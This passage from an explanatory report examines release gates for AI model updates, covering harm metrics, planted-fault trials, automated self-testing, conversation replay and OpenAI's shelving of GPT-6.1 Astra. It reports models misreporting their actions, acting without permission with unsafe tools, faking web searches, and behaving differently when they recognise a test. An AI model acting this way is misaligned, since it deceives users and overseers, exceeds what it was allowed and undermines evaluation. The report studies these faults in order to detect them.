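| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% to 19.1% | 3.2% to 4.4% | 12.9% to 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 62.4% to 54.9% | 37.6% to 29.2% | 2.1% to 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 38.6% to 33.9% | 20.5% to 18.2% | 31.1% to 40.0% |

Attacks drew harmful replies from GPT-5 more often than from GPT-4o, but GPT-5's harmful replies were milder. If a mildly harmful reply counts as 1 and a moderately harmful one as 3, GPT-5 did less harm overall as long as each more serious reply counts as more than about 3.6. The headline metric therefore got worse while total harm probably fell, the reverse of what happened with the triage update. OpenAI had also found that GPT-5's unsafe replies were milder than o3's.

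The Claude update looks worse under most weightings of the harm levels, because the share of ratings rose at every level except the highest, where it fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

Seventeen people rated the older models, and 12 different people rated the newer ones. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was mildly harmful or not harmful, so a stricter second group could explain some of the rise in mild ratings, but not the fall in serious ratings for GPT-5.

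### What incident reports leave out

None of these accounts shows how often updates shift errors towards costly kinds. Estimating that would require the number of updates developers released, including harmless ones, and the number their checks stopped. OpenAI gives a rare indication of the first number, saying it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of those five went badly wrong, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. This assumes the other four had no unnoticed faults. OpenAI doesn't say how many faulty updates it had caught before release.

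Incident reports are also more likely to cover faults that people can see. Tesla's drivers felt their cars brake and complained by the next morning, and the bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing cars. A chatbot that wrongly reassures someone may get a thumbs-up instead of a complaint. Published incidents may therefore include too few errors that go unnoticed, such as missed cases. Companies also wrote most of these accounts, so the explanations of what went wrong are largely their own.

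A regulator can sometimes infer that unreported cases exist. NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses after one incident. In the opening notice, *Investigation*, the agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. Mileage alone can't show how many there were. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, but not how many times its cars met a stopped school bus.

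## Release gates in trials, company practice and regulation

Some of the experts who tried the GPT-4o update of April 2025 felt that something was off, but OpenAI was not required to act on their doubts. A *release gate* is a check that an update must pass before it reaches users. It specifies in advance which results will stop an update and who may release it anyway.

### The parts of a gate

The table applies the eight parts of a complete gate to the triage model, in the order a team would use them. The last column shows one reasonable way for a hospital to divide the authority.

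| Part | Evidence it supplies | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Change in total cost when both versions answer the same cases | Product manager, with written reasons |
| Protected slices | Change in misses among urgent cases and other high-risk groups | Senior doctor |
| Declared margins | Whether the data rule out a rise of more than 0.02 per case | Nobody for the current test; the senior doctor may set a new margin for the next one |
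| Ceilings for grave errors | Whether fatal misses stay within 2 per 10,000 | Hospital safety board |
| Human review | Whether the severity grades are right, and faults that no test covers | Senior doctor |
| Limited rollout | Errors on a small share of live cases | Senior doctor |
| Monitoring | Rare errors, and errors that come to light late | Hospital safety board |
| Rollback | Whether the old version still works when the team restores it | Any engineer on duty may start it; only the senior doctor may reverse it |

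The first four parts need only test results, so the team can apply them to every candidate before it affects any patient. Reviewers then read the severe errors and a sample of the other changed answers.

A limited rollout provides evidence from real use, but patients bear the risk. Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 cases a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, which receives about 25 urgent cases a day. If the new version misses 30% of urgent cases instead of 20%, the team needs about 135 urgent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Collecting them takes five or six days, and in that time the new version misses about 14 more urgent patients than the old one would have.

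The team can avoid this harm by first running the new version in *shadow mode*, where it answers every live case but nobody acts on its answers. The new version would process enough urgent cases in about six hours, although the team might need longer to find out which ones it missed. Shadow mode can't show how staff would respond to the new version's answers, so a limited rollout is still useful afterwards.

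The person who can overrule a failed check should not be the one under pressure to release on time. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. Leadership can therefore overrule the safety group, but a board committee oversees its decisions. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

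### A trial with planted faults

One way to test a gate is to damage a system on purpose and check whether the gate detects the damage. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) did this with a system that uses GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets into queues. Policy checks test for forbidden behaviour, such as asking a customer for a password. Maiorano wrote two faulty prompts, one that skewed the sorting and one that left out key safety rules, and ran each on about 60 tickets from two collections.

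| Tickets | Prompt | Sent to the right queue | Passed policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Unchanged | 28.3% | 96.7% |
| Customer support | Skewed sorting | 35.0% | 88.3% |
| Customer support | No safety rules | 35.0% | 0% |
| IT | Unchanged | 38.3% | 93.3% |
| IT | Skewed sorting | 37.3% | 91.5% |
| IT | No safety rules | 40.0% | 0% |

The gate blocked all four faulty combinations. Removing the safety rules improved sorting accuracy in both collections, so a team that judged the prompt by that measure would have released it.

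The trial doesn't show how well the gate separates harmful updates from harmless ones. Any policy check would catch a prompt that fails on every ticket, but the skewed IT prompt differed from the unchanged one by only one or two tickets on each measure. Chance could easily produce such a difference, so a gate that blocks it would probably block many harmless updates too. Maiorano reports no trial with harmless changes, which would have measured how often the gate blocks them.

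The same study's test of an ordinary prompt revision is more informative because the revision wasn't meant to do damage. The new prompt replaced the definitions of the queues with advice on making decisions, added policy reminders and required a stricter output format. Replies became faster. Over three runs of 200 IT tickets, the number sent to the right queue rose from 236 to 245, but the number that failed the policy checks rose from 26 to 75. On customer-support tickets, sorting accuracy stayed about the same, while policy failures rose from 16 to 66.

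A weighted score could hide even the fall in policy passes on IT tickets. On ticket tasks, the most cautious of the harness's three weightings gives policy about 29% of the total, so the fall lowers the score by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and faster replies could make up for that. Maiorano therefore makes policy compliance a separate requirement that a high overall score can't offset.

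### Four weeks of automated self-testing

A second study followed a gate through real development. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating AI agents. Whenever developers merged a change into the main code, software put a bank of test questions to the assistant and scored it on five measures:

| Measure | Needed for release | Immediate rejection |
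|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% | Below 56% |
| Context kept over several turns of research | 90% | Below 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Sources given where an answer needs them | 80% | Below 56% |
| Response time, slowest 5% excluded | Under 15 seconds | |

A build that fell between the two limits would wait for engineers to review it. Over 38 runs, the gate passed 36 builds and rejected two. Both rejected builds completed all their tasks but gave sources for only half of the answers that needed them. Without the measure for sources, the gate would have passed both.

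The evidence that the gate works is weak, because only the first two runs failed. Maiorano also counts only builds that the gate rejected as severe failures, so the study can't detect any that the gate missed. Two people judged 60 of the assistant's replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate slightly more often than expected by chance, and the other no more often than chance. An AI judge rejected 9 of the 40 replies that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

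The thresholds have two weaknesses that other teams should avoid. The rejection limit is 70% of each target, so a build could fail almost a third of its safety tests and be held for review instead of rejected. The targets also don't take the previous version's results into account, so an update could have cut task completion from its 98% average to 80% without being stopped. A much tighter limit for grave errors and a comparison of each build with the last one would fix both weaknesses.

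### Aiming tests at the change

A gate can also fail because its test cases don't cover the behaviour that changed. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on repairs to ordinary programs. When a programming language changes, an old program may keep running but give different results. One program in the paper used to print "Priority.HIGH" and now prints "3". An AI model can repair such a program, but a wrong repair may also run without raising an error.

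The researchers built a menu of code fragments for each task and ran every repair that the menu allowed. Hidden tests established which repairs were correct. They then compared gates that differed only in the inputs they used, over 52 tasks:

| Inputs used by the gate | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and one based on the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
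| Typical inputs and up to three written by an AI model | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| As above, but only the inputs that the model marked as still valid | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The release note describes what changed in the language, so inputs based on it test that behaviour, while typical inputs often don't. The AI model that wrote inputs for the third gate saw the release note and the program's requirements, but not the program or the possible repairs. For the last gate, the researchers kept only the inputs whose old output the model classed as still correct. This filter more than doubled the number of wrong repairs released, because it removed many of the most revealing inputs.

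The extra input also helped when AI models chose the repairs themselves. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrong releases fell from 71 to 8 in 456 attempts, and correct releases rose from 320 to 353. Letting the model write its own tests before the repair reduced wrong releases only to 47.

Wrong repairs that imitate correct ones are harder to catch. Chen and colleagues added repairs that matched the old program's output on every typical input, and 16.8% of the wrong ones still passed even with the extra input. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input cut the share released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in the study, it cut the share only from 71.3% to 48.1%. That model wrote few wrong programs, so its result is uncertain, but a better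 model's remaining mistakes may be the ones tests are least likely to catch.

The 6.5% figure may be optimistic because the researchers wrote both the extra inputs and the hidden tests, and the two are often similar. The study also counts all wrong repairs equally, whether they misprint a label or produce a total that no longer matches a company's accounts.

These were repairs to programs, not AI models, but a team updating a model can use the same approach. It can write at least one test for each change, and more for changes that could cause costly errors. For the Claude Code bug, such a test would have resumed a session after an hour and continued it for several turns.

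### Replaying past conversations

Tests based on a list of changes can't cover side effects that nobody expects. For those, a developer can give the new model a sample of what users have actually asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove details that identify the user.
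2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of fault.
5. Count each known kind of fault with an automated grader. The rate is the forecast for real use.
6. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. Because the categories are kept separate, a team can weight the forecast for each one by how serious that kind of misbehaviour is.

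Replay correctly predicted whether a fault's real rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7, little better than chance. OpenAI publishes results from these prompts in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. If a category of fault gets worse from one system card to the next, that is a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that users will see more of it.

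Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, forecasts and real rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but most of that correlation could come from some faults always being much more common than others. A stricter test compares replay with the assumption that rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, but no better overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 faults, and replay was closer for 8 of these. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

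The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team relying on that forecast, with a ceiling of 10 per 100,000, would have released the model. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. According to Williams and colleagues, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

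Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a release gate that uses ordinary tests and still do harm in use.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools, working with about 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff. It let that model consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, and read from network services. With this access, a judge shown a real and a simulated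 session picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without it.

Testing can still miss rare harms, because even a million conversations may not contain one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to lead to harm and then correcting the estimate, as the triage team did with urgent cases.

Researchers outside a company can replay public conversations instead. In the same study, forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

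Monitoring after a release can look for faults that have no category yet. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how it uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood has worsened, and then to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This search could miss sycophancy, which tends to please users.

### OpenAI's process and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages for a model and requires a review before the model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed computing environment. When its staff start using the model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people want) and monitors it closely. When OpenAI releases the model to the public, it adds protection against misuse.

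OpenAI tightened this process after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

OpenAI also wants developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as the aviation and nuclear power industries already do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

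In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two areas:

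- It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The decision is a rare public example of a developer rejecting a more capable model because it made two kinds of error more often. Both kinds are harmful when a model works alone. If an agent deletes the wrong files and reports success, the user may not find out until the files are needed. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks could count that session as a success.

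OpenAI's description of the model as one that "didn't quite meet the bar" does not explain where the bar was.

 

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the quoted phrase when OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model. Outsiders could judge whether the same rule would stop a smaller decline only if they knew the measured rates and the margin that OpenAI applied.

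### Official rules on changed models

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that an update that markedly changes a product's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI medical devices and the World Health Organization's framework for AI in health both call for bias control and continued performance monitoring. According to the paper, such documents describe what developers must demonstrate but not how to test it.

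For the most capable general-purpose models, companies write many of the detailed rules themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and noted that new laws increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier AI, including those released to the public and, in some cases, those that only OpenAI's staff use. It deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, which would not normally include a rise in missed urgent cases at one hospital.

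With driving software, the Tesla and Waymo cases show the regulator acting after a release, through recall reports and inquiries.

### The case against strict gates

Gates take time and money. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, and OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Delay also harms the people a better model would have helped. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, models improved more slowly under cautious approval policies than under automatic approval.

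Whether it is worthwhile to delay updates for testing depends on how often they are harmful. Suppose a good triage update saves 500 a day in error costs, while a bad one adds 950 a day and stays in use for 30 days before anyone notices. A gate that takes two weeks and catches every bad update is worthwhile only if at least 20% of updates are bad. The threshold falls to about 2% if the gate takes one day. When a bad update could cause deaths, releasing it does more harm, so a longer test is easier to justify.

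Many checks take much less than a day. The median run in Maiorano's self-testing study lasted under seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds. A team can run such tests on every update and save slower ones for changes that could cause serious errors. Even with automation, teams have to decide how much testing is enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes 2025 reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

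Another objection is that developers learn to satisfy the tests. For example, a build could raise its score for sources in the marketing assistant's gate by attaching irrelevant ones. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on material close to the test cases. Keeping the final cases from the people who build the model and replacing those cases regularly both reduce this problem. Independent tests can also catch errors that a model misses when it checks its own work. In the code-repair study, nine of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs passed the tests the model had written for itself, but the input based on the release note caught eight of the nine.

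Strict gates can also block a large improvement because of a small, local fault. A team can sometimes avoid this by keeping the old version for the affected slice. If a triage update is worse only on messages that mention blood thinners, the hospital can send those messages to the old version and the rest to the new one. This works when software can identify the slice before the model answers. It would not have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can misreport its own actions in almost any task.
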